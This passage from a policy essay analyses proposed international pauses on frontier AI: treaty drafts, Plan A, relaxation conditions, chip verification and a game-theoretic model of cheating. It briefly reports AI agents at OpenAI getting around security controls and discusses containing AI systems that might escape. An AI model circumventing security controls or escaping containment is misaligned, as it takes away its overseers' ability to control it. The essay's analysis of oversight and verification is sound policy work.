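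The paper's case for wide membership resembles the reasoning behind the American outline of 1962. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. The next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up if only those two countries paused.

But the halt can begin before the rest of the world joins. The draft's closing articles, where treaties usually deal with entry into force, cover revision, withdrawal and duration, and list no states that must ratify first. Still, the agreement could hardly work without the United States and China, because they are the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs it. The council may add members later.

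The agreement would give other countries strong reasons to join. Only parties could own or operate large collections of AI chips, and states that don't join would face export controls and possibly sanctions. Given credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any party could take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

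A holdout under this draft therefore cannot keep the others from acting, as India can with the nuclear test ban. It also faces much harsher consequences for staying out than the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a state that never joined has not promised to tolerate an attack on its data centres. If that state had nuclear weapons, a strike would be dangerous to carry out, so the threat of one would be hard to believe.

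### What consensus protects, and what it blocks

Every decision the Executive Council takes on its own initiative needs consensus. A separate technical body can adjust details such as the training limits, but any council member can veto its decisions. If the United States wants to raise the upper limit to 10^25 and China refuses, the limit stays at 10^24. This suits a pause because neither government can loosen the limits without the other's consent.

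It also makes the limits hard to tighten. Suppose researchers find a better training method despite the ban, and systems trained with 10^24 operations become dangerous. The technical body would test new systems to detect this and could propose a lower limit, but either government could veto it. After a veto, the same limit would permit more capable systems every year.

Accusations between the two leading members are harder still to resolve. The council can demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or require a country to give up hardware once it "determines there was a violation". But the council has two members and decides by consensus, so the accused country can presumably block that finding. The accuser could then impose its own sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. If those failed, its remaining options under the text would be to withdraw or take a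 Protective Action against a nuclear-armed rival. The American outline of 1962 gave Washington and Moscow a similar veto over transitions, but it did not provide for the use of force if they disagreed.

Smaller members have little say in any of this. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it, and no one else has to ratify it. Scher and colleagues wanted the agreement to adapt quickly as technology changed, but a country such as India or France would join without knowing what two other governments might later require of it.

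### Stages without a test

An appendix describes a staged approach that ends with the full halt. Because governments are not yet willing to accept the whole agreement, they would start with less demanding confidence-building and transparency measures and take more substantial steps "as political will increases".

Making the next step depend on sufficient political will differs from the conditions in the American outline of 1962. Under that outline, a government could explain why Stage II had not begun by pointing to missiles not yet scrapped or a required state that had not joined. Nobody can verify whether political will is sufficient, and no party has a right to demand the next step when it is. Still, governments often build up arms control this way, as they did in 1963 with the partial test ban and the direct line between leaders.

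A gradual approach fits poorly with the authors' own view of the danger. They want training to stop before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe, because after that governments would also have to control how people run it. They also expect chips to spread and secret facilities to become more likely the longer governments wait. If the early stages last ten years, the final one may come too late to work as designed.

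The conditions for ending the halt are also loose. Scher and colleagues suggest a research field that has been solving alignment problems for several years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

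A party may leave by citing extraordinary events, as in most arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even then, other parties may attack it if it starts to build superintelligence. The proposal acknowledges that punishment did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

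These terms protect the states that remain, but they could discourage others from joining. A government unsure whether AI is as dangerous as the authors believe would give up its data centres with no realistic way to get them back. Finke warns that states which keep too little freedom under an agreement become more likely to break it.

### Plan A: two pauses with growth between them

The AI Futures Project also considered a long halt, called Plan S, but prefers to let AI advance slowly under supervision. In the discussion under its announcement, one author still called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

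Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the reasons for this choice in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The most important is that agreements collapse. New START has expired, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to fall apart within about three years. Inspectors would also miss some chips. The authors estimate that inspections could find 98.5 percent of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to build a decisive weapon. As chips and methods improve, dangerous training runs would eventually fit into small laboratories that nobody could monitor. An indefinite pause would therefore probably end at a bad moment, when somebody cheated or walked out.

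*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario that begins with a deal in the late 2020s. The United States and China declare where their AI chips are, and the whole world stops training new systems. This first stage ends, and training resumes, only when the two governments have agreed on joint rules after a long negotiation. Companies must then publish their methods and give outsiders access to their models.

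From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems in data centres that both countries inspect. A ceiling limits these systems' capabilities, and the two governments raise it for both countries at the same time. A common ceiling is an easy way to meet the 1961 demand for balance at every stage, but it would not keep the countries equal in other respects. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese one by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan addresses this by confining the fastest growth to jointly monitored economic zones.

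In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop again, once AI systems are about as able as the most brilliant people. They use huge numbers of these systems to study alignment, while guards, secure buildings and other AI systems keep the systems from escaping. The last transition comes around 2040, when people are very certain that AI systems are aligned. Governments then give AI control over some critical decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the systems go on to develop superintelligence.

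That final condition is the hardest to assess because much of the evidence would come from research by the systems whose trustworthiness is in question. Alexander acknowledges the problem and says the first task would be to make them honest enough to do useful alignment work. If they advised waiting until 2100, he would wait. He does not say how governments should respond if American systems advised going ahead and Chinese systems advised against it.

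### The states Plan A can do without

Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as recommending a deal "between all major world powers", but in the story only two are essential at the start. Other countries join later, almost as observers, and accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers their membership desirable but not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI on its own.

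This removes the problem of a long list of required states, but it may understate how much the plan needs from others. The factories that make the most advanced chips include TSMC's in Taiwan, whose status is the most dangerous dispute between the two main parties. The plan also puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival can reach them. Both host countries would receive payment, but either could ask for more once the two powers depended on it, much as Ukraine could over START I.

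China's agreement is uncertain too. According to the plan, the country that is behind in AI will welcome a deal that stops it from falling further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that so short a lead would persuade China to accept such intrusive inspections. China already leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and its leaders may not believe that a few months' delay would be fatal. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means each country's interest in signing depends on how it judges the race, and both might think they are winning.

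Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan requires each government to have the other's strengths. The United States would have to direct its companies as firmly as China does, and China would have to open itself to auditors as the United States can. Outside experts could tell officials what a data centre was doing, he argues, but could not give them the legal authority to close it.

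### Bargaining in place of a vote

Plan A has no voting rule. Countries generally ban a practice everywhere when most of them consider it unsafe, though the views of powerful countries count for more. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on systems that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider such systems safe but American regulators do not, so the dispute reaches the two presidents. They "bargain and threaten", and Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

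The critical essay treats the lack of a procedure for resolving disputes as the plan's main defect. Governments sign agreements to settle some questions by rules instead of raw power, but the United States and China would be putting their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve a dispute. The essay also suggests that the plan omits a procedure because any rule acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing. The two could deadlock if only they voted, and either could be outvoted if others voted too.

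The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought openness about research and a credible threat would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in each dispute.

The history of disarmament partly supports both of them. Even under the voting rule of August 1962, Washington and Moscow would have had to bargain in a serious dispute, but they would have known that Stage II could not begin while they bargained. In the 2031 story, it is unclear whether the Chinese company must stop work during the argument or may continue until somebody persuades Xi. Because AI can advance in weeks, whether work stops during a dispute could matter more than the final decision.

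### Undoing progress if the deal fails

Under Plan A, the two countries would build enormous numbers of data centres while the deal lasted, and could use them all to race if it ended suddenly. Disarmament agreements usually leave each party weaker if they collapse, because it has fewer weapons than before. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes a breakdown as a bigger risk than secret projects.

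The plan uses "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" so that neither country can leave the agreement and keep the computing power it built under it. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize China's data centres in Canada, and China destroys its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia the roles are reversed, with China moving to seize American data centres and the United States destroying its chips. The American chips there also stop working if China stops sending an encrypted signal, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

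In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson explains what would follow if this failed. If a chip shortage would have slowed AI progress and kept the risk of extinction at 10 percent without any deal, the extra data centres could remove that shortage and make the risk much higher. If the risk without a deal was already 99 percent, they could hardly increase it. The value of Plan A therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it, and experts disagree widely about that.

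In the discussion below the critical essay, its author also objects that no instrument shows when AI progress has become dangerous, as radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles. A government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. It might also destroy the chips for other reasons, for instance if its economy depended on them less than its rival's did. Under the nuclear treaties, a party that left endangered the others gradually, as it built new weapons. Under this proposal, one decision could wipe out a large part of two economies in a day. That risk would deter a careful government from breaking the deal, but it might also deter it from signing.

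### Limits first, conditions later

Finke observes that most other authors describe what an AI agreement should restrict, but few explain how governments would know when to lift the restrictions. He assumes a ceiling on training calculations, like the one in the draft agreement, which the parties raise one step each time they meet a relaxation condition. He also assumes that the NATO members and China have signed, that a few weaker competitors have not, and that no party can switch off another's chips.

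He looked at eight earlier agreements, including START I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol with its parent convention. None set a goal that would end the treaty once it was reached. Their drafters concentrated on time limits and early withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was unusually strict about departures. Any party could end it for everyone after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave that notice in 1934.

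Finke then rates possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to game it;
- verifiability, or whether the parties can agree that it has been met;
- sovereignty, or how much freedom each state keeps;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

He puts them in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments willing to sign would already see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war.

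| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
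| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in safety rates highly for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well. The parties could ask a council of experts, though governments might disagree with its judgement or weigh the risks of unemployment and extinction differently. They could also require a system to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours of testing, no tester defeated one such system on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days of its developers opening it to the public. A government that had relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too soon.

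The other conditions can fail in more political ways. A state that wanted the limits to continue could stage AI-related incidents. Finke notes that if the condition was a global development project that included a particular country, that country would gain considerable influence over how long the limits lasted. This is another holdout problem, but here the holdout prolongs restrictions instead of preventing them.

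Finke therefore recommends that governments impose limits at once and decide later on the conditions for relaxing them. The limits would last five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose those conditions. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed themselves to study the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts to the chemicals that deplete it. Under his proposal, however, AI developers would already be subject to limits during the study.

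### What happens after five years

If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the deadline, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke does not say what happens if they agree on neither, but the limits would most likely lapse, since the agreement is due to end after five years.

A reluctant government could therefore sign, wait five years, reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and resume training without having broken any promise. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because a government that likes the limits can keep them in place by refusing every proposal to relax them. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide for all if unanimity seems unlikely. This would stop a small NATO member from blocking a decision, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China.

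Finke points out that under a fixed time limit, companies that expect no renewal can use the last years to prepare for rapid growth. They might buy chips and build data centres, leading to a sudden jump in capability when the limits end. New missiles take years to build, but a company with idle data centres could start a larger training run the day after the limits expire.

Finke bases his four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match its members and begins building data centres. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre, which would use about as much power as a large power station produces, allows 12 months. He thinks members should be free to respond before that country catches up. If no such outsider existed, he would leave out the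 right to withdraw.

Four months' notice is short compared with the year in the draft agreement, and the departing state would keep its chips. By Finke's figures, American systems are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare before the United States resumed development. A withdrawal clause meant for dealing with an outsider could therefore frighten the other members most. That danger would be smaller if the two leading countries had to give longer notice, or if members could leave only after an independent body confirmed that an outsider was catching up.

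### What governments have said

Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Public statements since then suggest this is still true.

In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "the Chinese won't pause". Taken literally, this describes an unmet accession condition. It is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it leaves open whether the United States would stop if China did. President Trump has gone further, with a statement that did not depend on what China does. In a September 2026 report on his meeting with Xi, CBS News quoted him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

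After the summit in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Reuters. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, so there were no results as of early October. Like the direct line of 1963, the incident channel requires neither side to accept limits. It may be useful as a first stage, but neither government has described it as a step towards a pause.

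China prefers to give the United Nations a central role in governing AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks within the United Nations on creating an international institution for this purpose. A council of two, as in the 2025 draft, would give China equal standing with the United States but leave out the developing countries whose support China seeks. A United Nations body would include them, but it would also have more members who could object. China's support for such an institution is not an offer to pause and does not settle which countries would have to accept limits first.

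### What companies have said

Company leaders often explain their part in the race by referring to what others will do. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, believes superintelligence would arrive even if he took no part. Finke recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

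Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy the next month. It had pledged to stop developing more capable systems if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

The change makes a pause depend on rivals' progress rather than on whether they pause too. Suppose two equally advanced companies follow this rule and both consider their safeguards inadequate. Neither has a lead, so neither stops, although both would be safer if both did. A rule that each must stop once the other agrees to stop would solve this, but each would need a way to verify that the other had kept its promise.

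In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

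Only the second and third steps would slow AI development, and Anthropic cannot take either alone. It cannot coordinate an industry by itself, and a worldwide arrangement needs governments that have so far shown little interest. The step that both companies accepted would still be useful, because evaluators inside them could later confirm that a pause was real. In a staged treaty, this step would count as preparation for a later stage, which the two companies have begun although nobody has agreed to enter that stage.

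OpenAI has also stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. Late in September it paused training and much other use of its most capable models after its agents, AI systems that act on their own, got around security controls. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. This is a readiness condition, and OpenAI alone decides whether it has been met. A company can accept such a pause more easily than an open-ended one because it controls the restart. But OpenAI's competitors have promised nothing in return, and each further week gives them time to catch up.

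## Applying the 1962 conditions to a pause on frontier AI

A pause on frontier AI begins with a transition that imposes strict limits and ends with one that loosens them. Negotiators could attach the conditions of the 1962 American outline to either transition.

### Starting the pause or ending it

Suppose the United States and China are ready to pause, and Calva, the holdout in the invented missile treaty, now owns large data centres. If all three must join before the pause begins, they all keep racing to develop frontier AI for as long as Calva refuses. If the United States and China pause immediately but cannot resume training until Calva joins, its refusal keeps them paused while it continues training.

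| | Conditions on starting | Conditions on ending |
|---|---|---|
| Calva refuses to join | Nobody pauses | The United States and China stay paused; Calva keeps training |
| One state obtains an extension | Three more months of racing | Three more months of pause |
| Default in a deadlock | The race continues | The pause continues |

Before a pause begins, the right to a three-month extension gives countries more time to race, and the leading country could use it to finish a training run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two powers, assumes that computing power doubles every six months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end of that range, developers would have 1.4 times as much computing power after three months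 and get 1.3 times as much out of it, a combined gain of about 86 percent.

Once a pause has begun, using the same right extends it by three months. This suits a government that doubts the safety of new systems, but also one that is secretly training a new system and wants its rivals to stay paused.

Governments have reason to want the conditions at the start, since a rival might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The draft agreement of 2025 and Plan A both address this worry by having the United States and China start together, with other countries joining later.

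### Completion: what inspectors could confirm

Under the 1962 conditions, a state would have completed a stage by destroying weapons in front of inspectors. A pause would instead require states not to train certain systems, so inspectors would have to confirm that no state had trained them.

Inspectors could keep track of the chips they know about fairly well. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), they could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check it. If the record accounts for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a prohibited training run. But the inspectors would need a computer that both Washington and Beijing trusted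 not to leak secrets, which would be difficult to build.

Scher and Thiergart consider it more promising to slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently share the much larger amounts of data needed to train a system across many groups. As a last resort, operators could cut the power and let inspectors check that the chips stayed off.

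New AI chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or stop production if tracking failed.

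The weakest point is finding chips that someone has already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts of power and has cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The figure of 10,000 comes from one analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

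These sizes matter because even a small site can quickly exceed a strict limit. To calculate the times below, we again assume that the chips run at half their rated speed.

| H100 chips at a hidden site | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Time to reach 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good, but a determined state might hide it | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Good unless the owner hides it | 2 days | 6 years |
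| 1,000 | Poor | 3 weeks | Over 60 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 8 months | Over 600 years |

The draft agreement of 2025 uses the lower limit, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use the higher one. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody had secretly passed the higher limit within a year, but they could not have that confidence about the lower one. However, the higher limit would prevent less, because it would allow a thousand times as much computation in each training run.

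Better methods make this harder still. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, some techniques can be shown to work only in large training runs, which are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the field, so inspectors could also interview researchers, reward whistleblowers and review companies' code. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

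The United States' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) addressed a similar problem. In Stage III, parties would report any scientific discovery or invention of potential military significance. Expert groups would study it and, if necessary, recommend controls. A dishonest government could have hidden a discovery, as it could today hide a better way to train AI.

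A broken pause is also much harder to repair than an unfinished disarmament stage. A state that still had ten missiles to scrap could have done so during a three-month extension. A state that has trained a prohibited system can delete it but cannot prove that no copy survives. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Negotiators would therefore have to decide in advance how much certainty they need, and write the criteria that the drafters of 1962 did not specify. For a pause, the criteria might require inspectors to account for all declared chips and search every suspicious site above a certain size. Such a test could show that nobody has run a large, visible project, but it could not rule out a small, hidden one.

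### Readiness: which methods need more work

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research before anyone could use them, but readiness varies widely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established and video inspection as relatively established, but calls remote location checks novel. In a location check, a chip answers signals from several servers at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

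Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for inspectors or control the chip's connections to other chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses how to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

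If such tools had to be ready before a pause could begin, the race would go on for years while engineers built them. Governments could start with inspectors and power switches instead. The refined tools matter more for ending the pause, because inspectors would then have to tell permitted from prohibited training in data centres running at full speed. They would also make the pause cheaper. Barnett notes that owners of disconnected chips lose the income from running existing AI systems, which would create pressure to end the pause early.

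Governments could also start preparing before they agree to pause. The United States proposed a preparatory commission for the period between signature and entry into force, so that Stage I could begin at once. A similar body for AI could train inspectors and test equipment.

If the readiness condition for ending a pause used the 1962 phrase "all preparations", a government that wanted to prolong the pause could always name another unsolved safety problem. A short list of required tools and tests would make this harder.

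### Which states would have to join

The simplest accession condition names the required states. Any serious list would include the United States and China. South Korea and the Netherlands also have a good claim to be listed, because their companies could supply memory chips or chipmaking machines to a country that stays out. But a fixed list misses any unlisted country that later builds large data centres.

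A share threshold like the Montreal Protocol's, but based on current computing power, would adjust to such changes. But deciding which chips belong to which country would be difficult. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, by another Epoch AI estimate. By the location of the machines in May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

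| Share required | Counting by owner | Counting by location |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | The United States alone is enough | The United States alone is enough |
| 90 percent | Possible without China | Impossible without China |

As with nuclear warheads, a 90 percent rule could therefore let the agreement start without China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out smuggled chips, and a state that hid its chips would reduce its official share. To estimate where chips end up, negotiators might use customs and production records, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* does.

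Even accurate chip shares would be a poor guide to danger. China has about a twentieth of the chips, but estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Finke put it only six or seven months behind the United States. Developers can copy published methods without owning as many chips as the inventors.

Requiring all states to join would avoid the need to choose a measure, but universal membership is very unlikely. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 98 percent chance of joining, the chance that all of them joined would be about 2 percent.

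### Taiwan and the recognition problem

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although it began operating a plant in the United States in 2025. Inspectors could hardly track new chips without access to its factories. But Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, China claims it as a province, and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

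In 1962 Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations and had the right to sign a disarmament treaty for China, but Beijing controlled the army that the treaty needed to cover. A pause on frontier AI would face a similar problem. Beijing has held the seat since 1971, but it could not commit the chip factories needed for AI because Taipei governs them.

If an accession condition named Taiwan as a state, China would refuse to sign. If it covered "all states", the loophole of 1962 would return, because lawyers could argue that Taiwan was not a state, and the pause could begin without the world's most important chip factories. China could also sign on Taiwan's behalf, but its signature would not provide access to TSMC's factories, and Taipei would object to China's claim to represent it. Unlike an ordinary holdout, Taiwan might want to join but be kept out by other governments.

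The 1962 rule for admitting outsiders would not help much, because China would sit on the council that had to recommend them.

Taiwan already takes part in some international arrangements without being recognised as a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants since the 1970s under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A pause could use the same approach. Its condition could be met once inspectors were working at every plant that makes advanced AI chips, instead of once every required government had joined, and Taipei could admit the inspectors under a separate agreement. Beijing might still object to any document that Taipei signed, but it would not have to recognise a second Chinese government.

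### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Gan asks how long two rival powers would both find a pause worth keeping. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

If both pause, their AI systems stop improving and the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If the follower starts secret training at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it starts after a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the secret programme and restart its own training.

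The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter a follower from cheating. Gan gives each country a score for every outcome:

- 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the rival;
- 2.5 for a pause that both keep;
- 1.0 for a race;
- 0.6 for standing still while the other advances.

If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader restarts development and both end up in a race. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, the follower's expected payoff from cheating is about 2.5, the same as from keeping the pause. Monitoring therefore does not need to be nearly perfect to deter cheating, but at that detection rate a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

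Inspectors have to work much harder for a 32 percent chance of discovering a violation within six months than within 12, so monitoring costs more as the time to respond gets shorter. A kept pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, the two countries reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up.

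| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes a pause safer if countries keep to it. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to spend more on monitoring. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 is the month when the calculation stops applying, and monitoring is not yet too expensive at that point. All the dates assume a planned pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

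The results are much worse for rivals with equal computing power. A follower that was still six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and at the basic price of monitoring, the two would never agree to pause.

All these dates depend on assumptions. Gan acknowledges that some of the values behind the scores are not based on evidence, and he takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model includes only two countries, so it has no holdouts and cannot test an accession condition. It also treats being overtaken as a serious loss even if the follower's lead is temporary. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead during a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting.

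A pause becomes easier to break as chips accumulate, and this general point is more reliable than any of the dates. A cap on chip production would remove the cause, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Even with a cap, better methods could shorten the time available to respond, though this would happen more slowly if governments also restricted research.

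### A 12-month stage with a three-month extension

A pause could follow the 1962 timetable with a shorter first stage. The review would begin in month 9 and the parties would vote in month 12. An objection would extend the stage to month 15, when they would vote again.

| Schedule | Latest end | Immediate restart (limit 18.9) | One month to restart (limit 14.8) | Two months to restart (limit 10.9) |
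|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months plus 3 | Month 15 | Inside | Just outside | Outside |
| 9 months plus 1 | Month 10 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 36 months plus 3, as in 1962 | Month 39 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The 12-month stage meets the limit in the basic example with almost four months to spare, but only if the leader can restart the moment it discovers cheating. With a one-month delay in restarting, the stage runs slightly too long. The three-year stage of 1962 would pass the basic limit 17 months before it ended, even without an extension. That length suited missiles because a hidden missile did not become more dangerous over time.

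These limits apply to a pause that might continue after the second vote. If development were certain to restart in month 12, the follower would gain very little by cheating, because it would need the whole year just to catch up.

The extension changes this because it could give a cheating state time to get ahead of the leader. By Gan's figures, a follower that started cheating in roughly the first four months would catch up between months 12 and 15. It could ask for the extension, which is meant to protect cautious governments, and keep cheating while the leader stood still. One remedy is to make any state that asks for more time accept extra inspections during the extension, as the Executive Council could require under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

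### Three difficult cases

**Calva never joins.** If Calva had to join before the pause began, the pause would never begin. If it had to join before the pause ended, it would gain more the longer it refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor is perhaps a couple of years behind. With that lead, a 15-month pause would probably end before Calva caught up, but a 39-month pause would not. Requiring Calva to join before the pause could end would remove the protection of a short pause, because the two leaders would be held back until Calva chose to join.

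Such a condition is still useful because it keeps governments from restarting development while one country ignores the safety rules. But it works only if the parties can stop Calva from advancing in the meantime, mainly by denying it chips. If they cannot, they need a waiver that lets them resume without Calva. Unlike the waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, this one would let states loosen limits while a required state was missing, so it should require the consent of both leading powers.

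**The United States disputes a Chinese declaration.** Suppose China declares 1.1 million chips, and American intelligence suspects another 100,000 at a hidden site. If the United States used its 1962 rights to delay and then block the end of the pause, American developers would stay idle while training continued at the hidden site, if it existed. At month 12, three months of argument would use up about a third of the time the United States had to respond.

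The accuser therefore needs a quick answer more than a veto. The parties could give inspectors a few weeks to search the suspected site and allow the accuser to resume development if its rival refused. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent because it lets members demand short-notice inspections, but Scher points out that none has ever done so. A suspected AI site might also be on a military base, which either government would be reluctant to open. False accusations would be tempting too, since a refused inspection would release the accuser from the pause.

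**A state keeps asking for extensions.** The 1962 three-month cap on extensions has no effect on a pause if the limits stay in force after a failed vote. A government that wanted more time could vote no in month 15 instead of asking for an extension. Everyone would stay paused, perhaps beyond the point where either side could deter cheating.

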